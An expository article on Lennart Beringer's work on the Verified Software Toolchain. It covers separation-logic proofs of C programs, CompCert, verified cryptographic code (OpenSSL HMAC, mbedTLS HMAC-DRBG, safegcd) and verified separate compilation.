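# Lennart Beringer and the Verified Software Toolchain: machine-checked proofs about C programs

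## What the Verified Software Toolchain proves, and Beringer's part in it

The Verified Software Toolchain (VST) is a set of tools for proving that a C program does what its specification says. Andrew Appel, Lennart Beringer and others developed it at Princeton University. Its users write specifications and proofs in Rocq (called Coq until 2025), a proof assistant whose small kernel checks every step of a proof. Unlike a test, which covers one input, a finished proof covers every input that the specification allows. VST also connects to CompCert, a C compiler with its own machine-checked correctness proof, so what users prove about the C code also holds for the assembly code that CompCert generates from it.

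C programs are worth verifying because so much other software depends on them. Operating systems and cryptographic libraries protect buggy programs from each other, but as Cao, Beringer and colleagues point out in *VST-Floyd* (2018), those protections are also software, often written in C. A C program can write past the end of an array or read memory it has already released, and the language does not define what happens next.

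### Who built what

Beringer came to the Verified Software Toolchain from proof-carrying code, in which the supplier of a program includes a formal proof that it obeys some policy, and the recipient's machine checks the proof before running the code. According to the biographical note in Luke Muehlhauser's 2014 interview, *Lennart Beringer on the Verified Software Toolchain*, he worked on this at the University of Edinburgh and at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, focusing on how much memory or time a program uses and whether it leaks secrets. His Edinburgh doctorate, which the bibliography *Lennart Beringer* dates to 2002, was about an idealized asynchronous processor. By 2014 he was an Associate Research Scholar at Princeton. Princeton University's *Faculty* page still listed him in November 2025 but gave no title, so his exact position is unclear.

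Much of VST's foundation predates Beringer's involvement. Appel (2011), in *Verified Software Toolchain*, lists his principal coauthors in rough order of arrival: Sandrine Blazy, Aquinas Hobor, Robert Dockins, Beringer, and Gordon Stewart. Xavier Leroy and his collaborators at the French institute INRIA developed the compiler. Qinxiang Cao is the first author of the paper on proof automation, and Beringer is the second. Judging by the publications on Princeton University's *Verified Software Toolchain* page, Beringer's own contribution is clearest in the 2015 proof of OpenSSL's HMAC, a routine for authenticating messages, on which he is first author, and in his years of work on proving and compiling programs in separate parts. Author order is a crude guide to who did what, but it agrees with what he chose to talk about in 2014.

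### Triples and stars

VST's method starts from Hoare logic, whose basic statement is the triple {P} c {Q}. The c is a piece of program, and P and Q are assertions about the program's state, called the precondition and the postcondition. In VST, the triple means that if c starts in a state where P holds, it runs without a crash or undefined behaviour, and if it finishes, Q holds.

Triples can be chained: if {P} c1 {Q} and {Q} c2 {R} hold, then so does {P} c1; c2 {R}. For example, if x starts equal to a and y equal to b, then running `z = x; x = y; y = z` makes z equal to a after the first assignment, x equal to b after the second, and y equal to a after the third. Chaining the triples for these assignments proves that the code swaps x and y.

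Pointers spoil this, because two pointers may hold the same address, and then a write through one changes what the other points to. Separation logic is the standard repair. Write p ↦ 5 for "address p holds 5". The assertion P * Q then says that memory splits into two disjoint parts, with P true of one part and Q true of the other:

```
h satisfies P * Q   exactly when   there are h1 and h2 such that
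    h is the disjoint union of h1 and h2,
    h1 satisfies P,  and  h2 satisfies Q
```

Now store 3 at address p. (The star in front of p below is C's notation for the cell that p points to and has nothing to do with the star between assertions.)

```
{ p ↦ 5 * q ↦ 8 }    *p = 3;    { p ↦ 3 * q ↦ 8 }
```

The triple holds because the star guarantees that p and q are different addresses. An ordinary "and" does not guarantee this. The problem appears when both cells hold the same number, because a single cell could not hold both 5 and 8. Suppose we know only that p points to 5 and q points to 5. This is true if p and q are the same address, but then the assignment makes q point to 3 as well, so we can't conclude that q still points to 5. William Mansky of the University of Illinois Chicago, who now works on VST's foundations, uses such a pair of equal values to teach this in his course slides,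 *CS 472*.

The star avoids the need to add a clause such as "p and q differ" for every pair of pointers, as one would in ordinary logic. For n pointers, that would take n(n − 1)/2 extra clauses, or 45 for ten.

It also gives the frame rule:

```
from        {P} c {Q}
conclude    {F * P} c {F * Q}
```

The rule's only condition is that c must not assign to any program variable that F mentions. In the example, it is enough to prove {p ↦ 5} *p = 3 {p ↦ 3}, a statement about a single cell. The rule then adds q ↦ 8, or a description of a million other cells, without further proof. This lets someone verify a function once, looking only at the memory it touches, and use the result wherever the program calls it. Beringer told Muehlhauser that program logics had stayed weak for decades partly because they lacked this kind of modular reasoning about shared pointers.

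### One function from source to proof

List reversal is one of VST's stock examples. The function walks along a linked list and turns each pointer around:

```c
struct list *reverse(struct list *p) {
  struct list *w, *v, *t;
  w = NULL;
  v = p;
  while (v) {
    t = v->tail;
    v->tail = w;
    w = v;
    v = t;
  }
  return w;
}
```

CompCert's clightgen program first translates this code into Clight, a simplified C. Clight allows no side effects inside expressions and has one kind of loop, so `while (v)` becomes a general loop that begins by testing `v` and breaks out if it is null. If an expression reads memory more than once, clightgen splits up the reads with temporary variables, so VST's logic for Clight, Verifiable C, handles at most one memory access per command. Verifiable C has no rule for `goto`.

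Next the user says what the function should do. The functional specification is `rev`, the list-reversing function from Rocq's standard library, which operates on mathematical lists and involves no memory at all. The API specification ties `rev` to C's arguments and memory, and for that the user defines a predicate list(a, l), "the linked list starting at address a holds the elements of l". If l is empty, a is null. If l is h followed by r, then for some address b the node at a contains h and b, and, joined by a star, list(b, r) holds. Because of the star, no node can turn up again later in its own list, so the definition rules out cycles. In words close to the Rocq notation, the API specification is:

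```
for every list l and address a,
  before:   p = a,                      memory: list(a, l)
  after:    the result is some a',      memory: list(a', rev l)
```

Specifications are easy to get slightly wrong. Cao and colleagues give a natural-looking specification for a function that swaps two integers through pointers x and y, then note that it is too weak because it does not require x and y themselves to keep pointing to the same locations.

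The proof follows the code in execution order. *An Iris Instance for Verifying CompCert C Programs* (Mansky and Du, 2024) lists the proof commands, or tactics, used to verify `reverse`, which come from the automation library VST-Floyd. `start_function` sets up the goal. Each `forward` takes the current assertion and one C command, computes the strongest assertion that must hold afterwards, and produces a proof of that step. After `w = NULL`, for instance, the assertion records that `w` is null and is otherwise unchanged.

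At the loop the machine needs help. `forward_while` asks the user for an invariant, something true every time execution reaches the loop test. Here the invariant is that there are two lists, done and todo, such that

```
l = rev(done) ++ todo        memory: list(w, done) * list(v, todo)
```

where ++ joins lists end to end. At the start done is empty and todo is all of l. Each pass moves the head of todo to the front of done, which keeps the equation true. When v is null, todo is empty, so l = rev(done), which means that done is rev l, and w is the pointer that the specification asks for. A tactic named `entailer!` discharges most of the small implications along the way, but finding the invariant takes understanding of the algorithm. In larger programs this is where the labour goes. *Certifying C program correctness with respect to CompCert with VeriFast* (2021), which concerns a rival verifier,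 describes VST as semi-automatic for this reason.

Finally the user types `Qed`, and Rocq's kernel checks the whole proof. VST-Floyd is a large body of code and surely has bugs, but a buggy tactic cannot get a false theorem accepted, because it can only fail or build a proof that the kernel rejects.

Verifying a whole program takes one such proof per function, and each proof may assume the specifications of all the others. To avoid circular reasoning when functions call each other or themselves, the logic's soundness proof uses a count of execution steps that users never see. Roughly, a claim about n steps relies only on claims about fewer steps.

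### From the proof to the running program

This proof is a derivation in a logic whose rules could be wrong. Two further theorems, both machine-checked in Rocq, connect the proof to the program's execution. The VST team proved that Verifiable C is sound, meaning that whatever its rules derive about a program is true when the program runs according to CompCert's formal semantics of Clight. Leroy's team proved that when CompCert compiles a program, any safe execution of the source corresponds to a safe execution of the assembly with the same observable behaviour.

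Each theorem needs the other. CompCert's theorem covers only safe executions, and without some way to establish safety, Appel wrote, the compiler is like "a highly overengineered hammer without any nails." Verifiable C provides a way to prove safety. Together, the theorems remove both the C semantics and the compiler from the list of things one has to trust, because a mistake in either would have broken a proof. Cao and colleagues list only Rocq's kernel and the formal description of the target's assembly language as the remaining trusted base. That is correct for the theorem, but someone relying on the program also has to trust that the specification describes what they wanted and that the chip matches its description.

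The chain of proof from C to assembly also depends on using CompCert. If the same source is compiled with GCC, the proof still holds for the C code but no longer extends to the assembly. CompCert's original theorem assumes that the whole program is compiled at once, a limitation that Beringer spent years working on.

Verifying `reverse` in VST proves memory safety, so the function never dereferences a null or dangling pointer or accesses memory out of bounds. It also proves partial correctness, meaning that if the function returns, the result is the reversed list. A function that loops forever satisfies every postcondition, so VST doesn't prove that a program finishes, nor does it prove anything about speed. Appel explains that VST's specifications deliberately describe only what a program exchanges with the outside world. This leaves the compiler free to rearrange everything else, but it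 also means that nobody can state a running time in them. That hardly matters for reversing a list, but it can matter for cryptographic code, since an attacker may be able to work out a key from how long an operation takes.

### What Beringer said in 2014

Muehlhauser interviewed Beringer in May 2014 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. Asked what VST had achieved, Beringer listed the program logic first and stressed how much it can express, including rules for locks in multithreaded programs. He also listed the tactics and a shape analysis, which automatically checks how a program's pointers link up and has its own soundness proof. He and Leroy's group were still working to extend CompCert's theorem to threads that share memory and to separately compiled modules. He acknowledged that this was hard because optimizing compilers routinely move or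 delete pointers that modules pass to each other.

Beringer knew of no other project with VST's combination of features: an expressive logic for a mainstream language, a machine-checked soundness proof, a link to a verified optimizing compiler, and enough automation for nontrivial programs. He said that Microsoft's tools, such as VCC and Dafny, had excellent automation because they used solvers that settle logical formulas without human help, but that they lacked a machine-checked proof of their own soundness. He would not be surprised if Microsoft eventually joined these tools to its work with proof assistants to produce a fully checked toolchain for C#. Bedrock, Adam Chlipala's framework, was more like VST. It produces verified assembly code directly and lets pieces of code interact in ways that C's calling convention forbids. Beringer said that VST was borrowing some of its proof techniques.

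The combination was still rare ten years later. RefinedC, a newer system, gives machine-checked proofs about C with much less manual work, but Mansky and Du note that its model of C has no formal connection to executable code.

Muehlhauser also asked how the world would differ for programmers in ten years if the project kept going well. Beringer listed likely users but gave no dates or numbers. The list included C programmers who write high-assurance software or medium-sized libraries, such as cryptographic ones, and functional programmers who want to relate their code to faster C. He said system designers could use specifications as much richer interfaces than C header files, and could safely swap components that met the same specification. Educators could use specifications to divide up their material.

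Educators got a textbook on Verifiable C, which Princeton University lists as a 2020 volume by Appel and Cao. VST was also applied to cryptographic libraries. Everyday C programmers who use it are harder to find. Mansky and Du cite cryptographic functions, a message-passing system and a web server as VST's successes with real programs. These all come from research papers, though a company using VST would have no particular reason to publish.

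AI does not come up in the interview, though the host might lead readers to expect it. The closest topic is code synthesis, for which Beringer suggests verifying the tool that generates programs instead of each program it generates. Searches on his name found no later public statement by him about AI.

### The software in 2026

VST is moving to a new foundation. The original logic rested on a framework that the team had built itself. Nearly everything in it was specific to C, and it had become hard to maintain. Meanwhile, other researchers had built Iris, a general framework for separation logic in Rocq, and adapted it to parts of Go, Rust and WebAssembly. In *Bringing Iris into the Verified Software Toolchain*, Mansky (2022) first tried adding features of Iris to the old system, but he later reported that each one made the soundness proofs more complicated.

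Mansky and Du rebuilt VST's logic on top of Iris. They re-proved the same rules against the same definition of safety, so a proof in the new system guarantees what it did in the old one. The code for the program logic shrank from about 67,000 lines to about 44,000. When their paper was published, 13 of VST's 20 basic examples worked, including `reverse`, and bugs in the rebuilt tactics kept the other seven from working. Beringer's role seems to have been small, since Mansky and Du thank him in the paper for comments on a draft.

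Princeton University's *Releases* page labels the first betas of version 3.0, from April 2024, "VST on Iris". Releases of the older version 2 continued alongside the betas. Rocq's *package coq-vst* (2025) lists no Iris dependency for version 2.16, published in November 2025, while Rocq's entry for 3.1beta, published that June, lists Iris as a requirement. The newest release in Rocq's package index (2026) is 3.2beta, published on 7 September 2026, so the Iris version was still in beta about two and a half years after its first beta release.

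Concurrency remains an open problem for VST. Beringer had discussed lock invariants early in his 2014 account, and Iris was made for concurrent programs. But CompCert's semantics is strictly sequential, so Mansky and Du could prove their soundness theorem only for single-threaded programs. An earlier extension of VST for programs with locks needed five layers of semantics and changes to CompCert's own proofs, and Mansky and Du describe it as unfinished. Users can specify and verify multithreaded C programs in VST's logic, but as of Mansky and Du's paper, those proofs did not extend all the way down to assembly.

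## Verified cryptographic code: OpenSSL's HMAC and mbedTLS's random bit generator

HMAC is a method for checking that a message comes from someone who holds a shared secret key. The sender uses the key k to compute a short tag, HMAC(k, m), from the message m, and sends both. The receiver computes the tag again and compares. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library written in C, contains an implementation. Beringer, Petcher and colleagues (2015), in *Verified correctness and security of OpenSSL HMAC*, proved in Rocq that this code computes the function in the US federal standard. They also proved that the function is secure, given some assumptions about the hash function inside it. The definition is short:

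```
HMAC(k, m)  =  H( (k ⊕ opad) ‖ H( (k ⊕ ipad) ‖ m ) )
```

Here H is the hash function SHA-256, which turns a string of bytes into 32 bytes. The symbol ⊕ is bitwise exclusive-or, ‖ joins two strings, and opad and ipad are fixed constants. HMAC pads the key with zeros at the end to reach 64 bytes, first hashing it with H if it is longer than that. The outer hash prevents an attack that would work on the simpler tag H(k ‖ m). SHA-256 processes its input in 64-byte blocks and outputs its entire internal state, so an attacker who saw the simpler tag for one message could continue from that state and compute the tag for a longer message.

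### From the standard to the C code

The functional specification transcribes the federal standards into Rocq. HMAC needs only a few definitions, and SHA-256 needs 169 lines. The SHA-256 specification comes from Appel's *Verification of a Cryptographic Primitive*, which also proves OpenSSL's SHA-256 code correct. Appel wanted to run the specification on examples to catch transcription errors, but one of the standard's formulas is recursive, with four calls at each step, so a literal version takes exponential time. He wrote a faster functional program, proved it equal to the specification, and ran that inside Rocq. Its results matched those of standard implementations, though it took a quarter of a second per block, a million times slower than the C code.

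The API specification then ties the function to C's memory. Leaving out the conditions on lengths, it amounts to this:

```
before:  key at kp * message at mp * SHA-256's constants * 32 writable bytes at md
after:   key at kp * message at mp * SHA-256's constants * HMAC(key, message) at md
```

As with list reversal, a proof of this specification rules out buffer overruns. Heartbleed, the OpenSSL bug that became public in 2014, let attackers read a server's memory through an unchecked copy. Appel cites a report that the commercial analyser Coverity missed the bug because the path from the network input to the copy was too complicated. A correctness proof has to account for every such path.

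OpenSSL lets callers supply a message in pieces, which makes its code harder to specify than one would expect from the HMAC formula. Beringer's team wrote a separate specification for each of the functions that start, extend and finish a computation, using an abstract record of what the program has hashed so far. They then proved that calling the functions in order yields HMAC(k, m), where k is the key and m is the whole message.

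| Part of the work | Lines of C | Lines of Rocq |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the SHA-256 code | 248 | 6,574 |
| Proof of the HMAC code | 134 | 2,832 |
| Security of HMAC | | 472 |
| Joining the two definitions of HMAC | | 4,010 |

Much of the proof of the C code is about bookkeeping. The SHA-256 function that scrambles a block has 81 lines of C and took 1,640 lines of proof. The function that accepts more input, which mostly moves leftover bytes in and out of a buffer, has 38 lines of C and took 1,682 lines of proof. Appel called the total "simply too much work" and suspected that his proof could be cut to 2,000 lines. Rocq took 43 minutes to check it, and while he was writing it, moving the proof past one line of C could take two minutes.

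### The security theorem

Correct code for a weak algorithm protects nobody, so the team also needed a mathematical definition of security. They used the standard one, that HMAC should be a pseudorandom function. Take a function f with a secret key and let an attacker play one of two games. In the real game, a computer picks a random key k and answers each query x with f(k, x). In the random game, it answers each new query with fresh random bits and each repeated query with the same bits as before. The attacker ends by outputting 0 or 1, and the attacker's advantage is

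```
| Pr[attacker outputs 1 in the real game] − Pr[attacker outputs 1 in the random game] |
```

An attacker who guesses blindly has advantage 0, and one who always tells the games apart has advantage 1. The function is pseudorandom if every attacker with feasible computing power has a negligible advantage. Pseudorandomness also makes tags hard to forge, because an attacker who could forge a message's tag could then query that message and check whether the answer matched, which it almost never would in the random game.

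The theorem bounds the advantage of any attacker A against HMAC:

```
Adv(A, HMAC)  ≤  Adv(B1, h is pseudorandom)
               + Adv(B2, finding a collision in h*)
               + Adv(B3, h with key and input swapped is pseudorandom)
```

The function h is SHA-256's compression function, which mixes one block into the internal state, and h* applies h to each block of a message in turn, starting from a secret state. A collision is a pair of different messages with the same output. In the swapped game, the attacker may also XOR chosen values into the secret key. HMAC needs this stronger assumption because it derives two keys from one by XORing it with opad and ipad. The proof constructs B1, B2 and B3 from A, so a good attack on HMAC would give a good attack on SHA-256's internals.

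As an example with invented numbers, suppose no feasible attacker has an advantage above 2^-80 in any of the three games on the right. Then no feasible attacker has an advantage against HMAC above 3 × 2^-80, or about 1 in 4 × 10^23.

Mihir Bellare and colleagues had proved a theorem of this kind on paper in 1996, and the Rocq version is a variant of theirs. But they defined HMAC on strings of bits with adjustable block sizes, while the federal standard defines it on bytes. Proving the two definitions equivalent took 4,010 lines, more than eight times as many as the security proof. The security proof is shorter partly because it uses a separate library for reasoning about cryptographic games, and about 3,000 of the 4,010 lines would work for other compression functions. Even so, most of the new mathematics in the cryptographic half went into the equivalence proof.

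The security proof requires that SHA-256's padding never turn two different messages into the same padded message. Bellare's 1996 paper covers padding in one sentence, but plugging the byte-based padding into the bit-based definition violates this requirement, because different strings of bits can turn into the same bytes. The C code accepts only whole bytes, so the team met the requirement by restricting the theorem to messages whose length is a multiple of eight bits.

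### What the proof leaves to trust

Beringer and colleagues call their result end-to-end, and within Rocq it is: each proof starts from exactly the statement where its neighbour stops. Outside Rocq, quite a lot still has to be right. Combining their list with Appel's longer one gives the following trusted base:

- the transcriptions of the two standards and the API specifications;
- the definition of a pseudorandom function and the stated assumptions about SHA-256;
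- CompCert's description of x86 assembly language;
- the assembler, the linker and the processor;
- Rocq's logic and axioms, its kernel of over 10,000 lines, and the OCaml compiler and runtime that the kernel needs.

Rocq has bugs, but they are probably not the main worry. In December 2013, users found that a bug in how the then-current version checked that functions terminate let them prove a contradiction from an axiom that VST relies on. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, cite about one critical bug a year. They think it highly unlikely that anyone would exploit one by accident and have the error slip past both code inspection and testing.

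CompCert's unverified parts have a worse record. According to CompCert's website, no proof covers the translation of source text into a syntax tree, or assembling and linking. The lack of a proof for the first step hardly affects VST, because if the parser produced the wrong syntax tree, the user would be proving things about the same wrong program that CompCert compiles. CompCert's last verified stage produces a data structure, and unverified code then expands its compound instructions and prints the result as assembly text. Monniaux and Boulmé describe a faulty test in the expansion of memory copying that made CompCert emit wrong code for four processor families. The compiler, assembler and linker reported no errors. The x86 was not affected, but it depends on unverified code of the same kind.

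They also found that the assembly descriptions were wrong in several places about which registers an instruction overwrites. None of these errors seems to have produced wrong code, but someone could have added an optimization, completed every proof, and still had a compiler that miscompiled programs.

The verified C code comes from OpenSSL 0.9.1c, dated March 1999, and differs from the code people run today. It predates OpenSSL's "engines", the library's own object system for connecting components. The team also removed the generic layer that lets HMAC work with other hash functions. They believed Verifiable C could handle both features but would need more complex proofs. The result is therefore evidence that VST can be used to verify real library code, but it reassures users of current OpenSSL only indirectly.

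Nobody knows how to prove the assumptions about SHA-256. Appel described the whole as a "chain of proofs with a hole"; the hole is these assumptions, and this sort of cryptography always relies on unproven assumptions like them.

Cryptographers also dispute whether the theorem uses the right definition of security. Daniel Bernstein, and separately Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, argued that Bellare's guarantees have little practical value because they do not properly account for what an attacker can compute in advance. Beringer and colleagues replied that this "may well be true", and that if theorists produced a better definition, only the security definition and its proof would have to change. That is a good defence of how they organised the work, but it concedes that the current definition may be poor. People have to judge that themselves, because a proof assistant can only check that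 HMAC meets the definition it is given.

The HMAC proof does not cover side channels, which is its most important omission for cryptography. A program can reveal a key through its running time, its power use, its behaviour when someone induces a fault, or the data it leaves in memory. VST's specifications cannot express running time. Beringer and colleagues answer that the verified program is ordinary C, so anyone can run existing side-channel analyses on it. That helps, but CompCert's theorem does not cover timing, so a timing result about the C source need not hold for the assembly. It would be better to analyse timing in a language closer to machine code, as Gilles Barthe and colleagues did with one of CompCert's low-level internal languages.

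### A random bit generator

Two years later the group moved on to deterministic random bit generators, for which testing is nearly useless. Computers have little true randomness, so cryptographic software uses these generators to stretch a short random seed into a long stream of bits. If a designer secretly fixed the seed, the output would still pass every statistical test, but the designer could predict all of it. Something similar seems to have happened with Dual EC, a generator standardised by the US agency NIST. Whoever chose one of its constants could reconstruct its internal state from a small amount of output. The National Security Agency allegedly planted that weakness, and intruders exploited it in Juniper's network equipment from 2012 to 2015.

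Ye, Green and colleagues (2017), in *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG*, with Beringer among the authors, verified a different NIST generator as implemented in mbedTLS, another C library. It keeps a secret key k and a block v, and builds everything from HMAC:

```
Generate n blocks:   n times:  v = HMAC(k, v), output v
Update:              k = HMAC(k, v ‖ 0x00),  then  v = HMAC(k, v)
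```

The theorem compares this output with truly random bits:

```
attacker's advantage  ≤  calls × ( Adv(HMAC) + (1 + blocks per call)² / 2^η )
```

where η is the number of bits in a block. The proof replaces the generator's output with random bits one call at a time. An attacker can notice a replacement only by telling HMAC from a random function, or if two blocks within the call happen to coincide, and the two terms in the bracket cover these cases. Ye and colleagues worked out an example with 2^48 calls, ten 128-bit blocks per call, and an attacker with a million one-gigahertz processors running for a year. If nobody knows a better attack on SHA-256 than brute force, that attacker's advantage is about 2^-52.

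The security proof covers Generate and Update. It assumes that the generator starts from a perfectly random k and v, because Ye and colleagues could not prove the security of Instantiate, which sets them from the seed. NIST's design feeds the seed to HMAC as the message, under a constant key. The existing proofs that HMAC can extract good randomness from imperfect randomness need a random key, so they may not apply. Ye and colleagues also left the security of Reseed, which mixes in fresh randomness, unproved. They gave no separate reason, but noted that proving recovery after a break-in would require specifying how fast new randomness arrives. They did prove that the C code for both Instantiate and Reseed follows the standard.

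Several real generators have failed in the part left unproved. In 2006 a developer at Debian, a Linux distribution, deleted a line from OpenSSL's seeding code. That left at most about 15 bits of unpredictability, or some 33,000 possible seeds, and nobody noticed the flaw for two years. Ye and colleagues argue that verification would probably have prevented this. VST would have rejected the original code, which read partly uninitialised memory, and a different seeding bug would have blocked one of the later proofs. They also admit that no proof helps if a hardware source delivers bits that are not random. Their claim of "no backdoors, purposeful or otherwise" is fair for Generate and Update, but only against an attacker who fixes the requests in advance.

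No one ships the exact program that Beringer and his colleagues verified. Their HMAC proof covered OpenSSL's code, so they redirected mbedTLS's HMAC calls to that code. They also had to delete the keyword `volatile`, which Verifiable C does not support. In mbedTLS, `volatile` stops the compiler from removing a step that wipes a secret array after its last use. Without it, the verified code may be less safe than the original, because a compiler may remove the wipe. The correctness proof would still hold, because the specification does not cover what is left in memory.

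The security proof took about 4,500 lines and five person-months. The proof of the C code took about 10,200 lines but only two person-months, including connecting it to the other proofs, and a newcomer to Verifiable C did much of it. So line counts are a poor guide to labour, and the HMAC figures may mislead in the same way. Joining the two specifications took only about 700 lines this time, probably because the team had written both from the same NIST document. The team reports no bug in mbedTLS, but Rocq did catch mistakes in their own definitions, including a mistyped variable that made a lemma impossible to prove.

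### A proof from outside the group

The proofs described so far come from VST's own developers and their collaborators. In *Formal Verification of the Safegcd Implementation* (2025), O'Connor and Poelstra of Blockstream, a Bitcoin company, use VST to verify a function in libsecp256k1, the library that replaced OpenSSL in Bitcoin's code. The function computes modular inverses, which digital signatures require. The inverse of x modulo m is the number that gives remainder 1 when multiplied by x and divided by m. For example, the inverse of 3 modulo 7 is 5, since 3 × 5 = 15 = 2 × 7 + 1.

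The function uses safegcd, a fast algorithm that Bernstein and Bo-Yin Yang published in 2019. Bernstein warned against using it in production before someone had verified it by computer. The hard part is showing that the algorithm always stops, and by 2021 a Rocq proof had shown this for 256-bit inputs. The C code was a separate problem because it is heavily optimised. It runs 62 steps of the algorithm as a batch, and its inner loop defers some of each pass's arithmetic to the next pass. The loop invariant has to account for three variables being wrong by some power of two.

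O'Connor and Poelstra verified one of the library's four versions of the function, the 64-bit one whose running time depends on its input. The library creates signatures with a constant-time version, to protect the secret key, and runs the verified version afterwards as a check. O'Connor and Poelstra replaced two structure assignments that Verifiable C could not handle with field-by-field copying. VST proves only partial correctness, which does not include termination, so they proved that the main loop's counter never exceeds 12 and checked the other loops by reading the code.

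O'Connor and Poelstra found no bug but describe a "close call". The code stores large numbers as arrays of digits and drops the top digit once the numbers are small enough. Signed formats like this have one more negative value than positive, so an 8-bit number can be −128 but not +128. If a variable held the most negative value and the next batch flipped its sign, the result would not fit, and the function would return a wrong answer. The library's documentation showed only that the numbers never grow in absolute value, which does not exclude such a flip. O'Connor and Poelstra proved a sharper bound that excludes it. Random testing would almost never have triggered the error, but an attacker might have been able to construct an input that did.

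## Proving and compiling a program in separate parts

CompCert's original theorem covered whole programs, and in 2014 Beringer named separately compiled modules as unfinished work. Programmers compile C files one at a time and link the results, and the files pass pointers to each other. The difficulty already appears in a program of two short files:

```c
/* a.c */
void g(int *p);
int f(void) {
  int x = 0, k = 7;
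  g(&x);
  return x + k;
}

/* b.c */
void g(int *p) {
  int t = 3;
  *p = t;
}
```

Calling f returns 10. In CompCert's model of memory, each local variable of the C program starts out in a block of its own, and an address is a block plus an offset within it. The compiler then rearranges this. Nothing takes the address of k, so k can move into a register. The variable x has to stay in memory, and the compiler puts it in f's stack frame, a single block that also holds things the C program has no name for, such as register values that f must restore before it returns. The layout might be:

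```
C program                  compiled program
x: its own block           f's frame, offset 8
k: its own block           no memory (k is in a register)
nothing                    f's frame, offset 0: a saved register
```

The function g may write to x, but if it overwrote the saved register, f would pass a corrupted value back to its own caller. Early versions of CompCert avoided the issue by assuming that external functions take only numbers and do not access shared memory. Beringer, Stewart and colleagues point out in *Verified Compilation for Shared-memory C* (2014) that this assumption excluded even the Linux system calls `read` and `write`, which take the address of a buffer.

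### Modules that meet only at calls

Their answer begins with a model of how modules interact. A module runs by itself until it calls a function defined elsewhere. It then waits, and resumes with a return value and a memory that other code may have changed. To fit the model, a language only has to define how a function starts, how it takes a step, when it is waiting on an external call, how it resumes, and when it has finished. C, assembly and all of CompCert's intermediate languages fit, so a call from C into assembly needs no special treatment.

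A compiler phase is correct, in this model, if some relation between the states of the original module and the translated one holds at the start and survives every step. When f calls g, the proof has to re-establish the relation after g returns. For that it assumes two things about g:

1. In the program before translation, g does not change memory that the compiler is going to remove, such as k's block.
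2. In the program after translation, g does not change memory that has no counterpart in the original, such as the saved register.

CompCert has about twenty phases, so proofs for single phases must combine into one for the whole compiler. The hard case is again the return from an external call. The combined proof starts with the memories after the call in the first and last languages, but it also needs a memory for the language in between. Beringer and colleagues proved that a suitable memory always exists. Leroy changed CompCert's memory model to make this possible, partly at their suggestion. Beringer and colleagues then converted the proof of one phase to the new method. They considered this phase, which takes variables like k out of memory, among the trickiest.

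The method failed when CompCert compiled b.c as well, because the two assumptions about g then had to be proved, and they were false as stated. g breaks the first by writing to its local variable t, which the compiler removes from memory. It breaks the second if it saves registers in its own frame, because that memory has no counterpart in C. Both writes are harmless, and the rule should allow them while keeping g out of f's hidden memory, but the 2014 relations did not record which memory belonged to which module. In the same paper, Beringer and colleagues described this problem as a subject of active research.

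### Compositional CompCert

Stewart, Beringer and colleagues (2015), in *Compositional CompCert*, added the missing record. Each module's proof now divides memory into the module's own blocks and those of its environment, and also tracks which blocks the two sides have revealed to each other:

| Block | In the proof about f | In the proof about g |
|---|---|---|
| k | own, private | environment's, hidden |
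| x | own, public once f passes its address | environment's, revealed |
| t | environment's, hidden | own, private |

When f calls `g(&x)`, x and every block that g could reach from it by following pointers become permanently public. Later compiler phases may move a public block but not delete it, though they can delete a private one like k. Likewise, when g returns a pointer, any of g's blocks that f could reach from it become public.

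Each assumption now has a matching guarantee. The proof about f assumes that calls leave f's private memory alone. The proof about g must show that the compiled g writes only to its own blocks and to revealed ones, and that every write outside its own blocks matches a write by the C version of g.

The second half of that guarantee protects the saved register. Ownership applies to whole blocks, so f's entire frame counts as public once the address of x is shared. Suppose the compiled g wrote to offset 0 of the frame. Since x starts at offset 8, the C version of g would have to write to offset −8 of x's block. But x occupies offsets 0 to 3 of that block, so the write would be undefined behaviour, and the theorem covers only programs without undefined behaviour.

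The theorem of Stewart and colleagues also requires that a module write only to memory it allocated or could reach from its arguments, global variables, or the results of earlier calls. They show why with an assembly function that takes no arguments and writes 42 to the fixed address 0x28ac1c, where the caller's local variable happened to be stored on a Windows machine. The program ran when they compiled it with GCC without optimization, but crashed at the first optimization level. They blame the assembly function, because no optimizer could ever delete a variable if other modules were allowed to write to guessed addresses. They proved that every safe Clight module meets the requirement, since Clight cannot turn an integer into a usable pointer, but handwritten assembly needs a separate proof.

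The final theorem compares any number of linked Clight modules with the same modules after CompCert has compiled each one separately. Both versions run in the same surroundings, which may be more C, assembly, or even a mathematical relation written in Rocq. If the C version runs safely there, then either both versions terminate or neither does. The surrounding code can inspect memory and arguments whenever it gets control, and can get stuck if it finds a wrong value, so any difference it can detect becomes a difference in termination. The surroundings must obey the rule about addresses and a few technical conditions.

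Converting the compiler took about ten person-months. The first few phases took between a few weeks and a month each, and later ones a day or two. The proofs roughly doubled in length. The proof for the phase that lays out stack frames grew from 2,906 lines to 6,657. Common subexpression elimination, constant propagation and function inlining were still missing. The converted compiler supported only x86 processors, while CompCert also supported two other families.

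### Cheaper ways to the same end

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *Lightweight Verification of Separate Compilation*, objected that this was a heavy method for what most users need. Their version, SepCompCert, assumes that CompCert compiles every module. Then g is not an unknown function at all, and the linked program is simply a larger whole program. If a compiler phase T translates each function without looking at the others, then

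```
T(a.c) linked with T(b.c)   =   T( a.c linked with b.c )
```

and the existing whole-program theorem already covers the right-hand side. Thirteen of CompCert's 19 phases have this property. For the other six, Kang and colleagues had to show that the compiler's analyses stay correct when they see one file instead of all of them.

One analysis did not, because it made an assumption about `extern const` variables that was valid only for whole programs, so CompCert could miscompile programs built from several files. The original theorem did not cover such programs, so proving it could not have revealed the bug. Kang and colleagues also found a false axiom about the helper functions for 64-bit arithmetic. The conversion took less than two person-months, including understanding the old proof, and covered every optimization and all three processor families. The result is well worth the effort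 if all the code is C, but it does not help if g is handwritten assembly or comes from another compiler.

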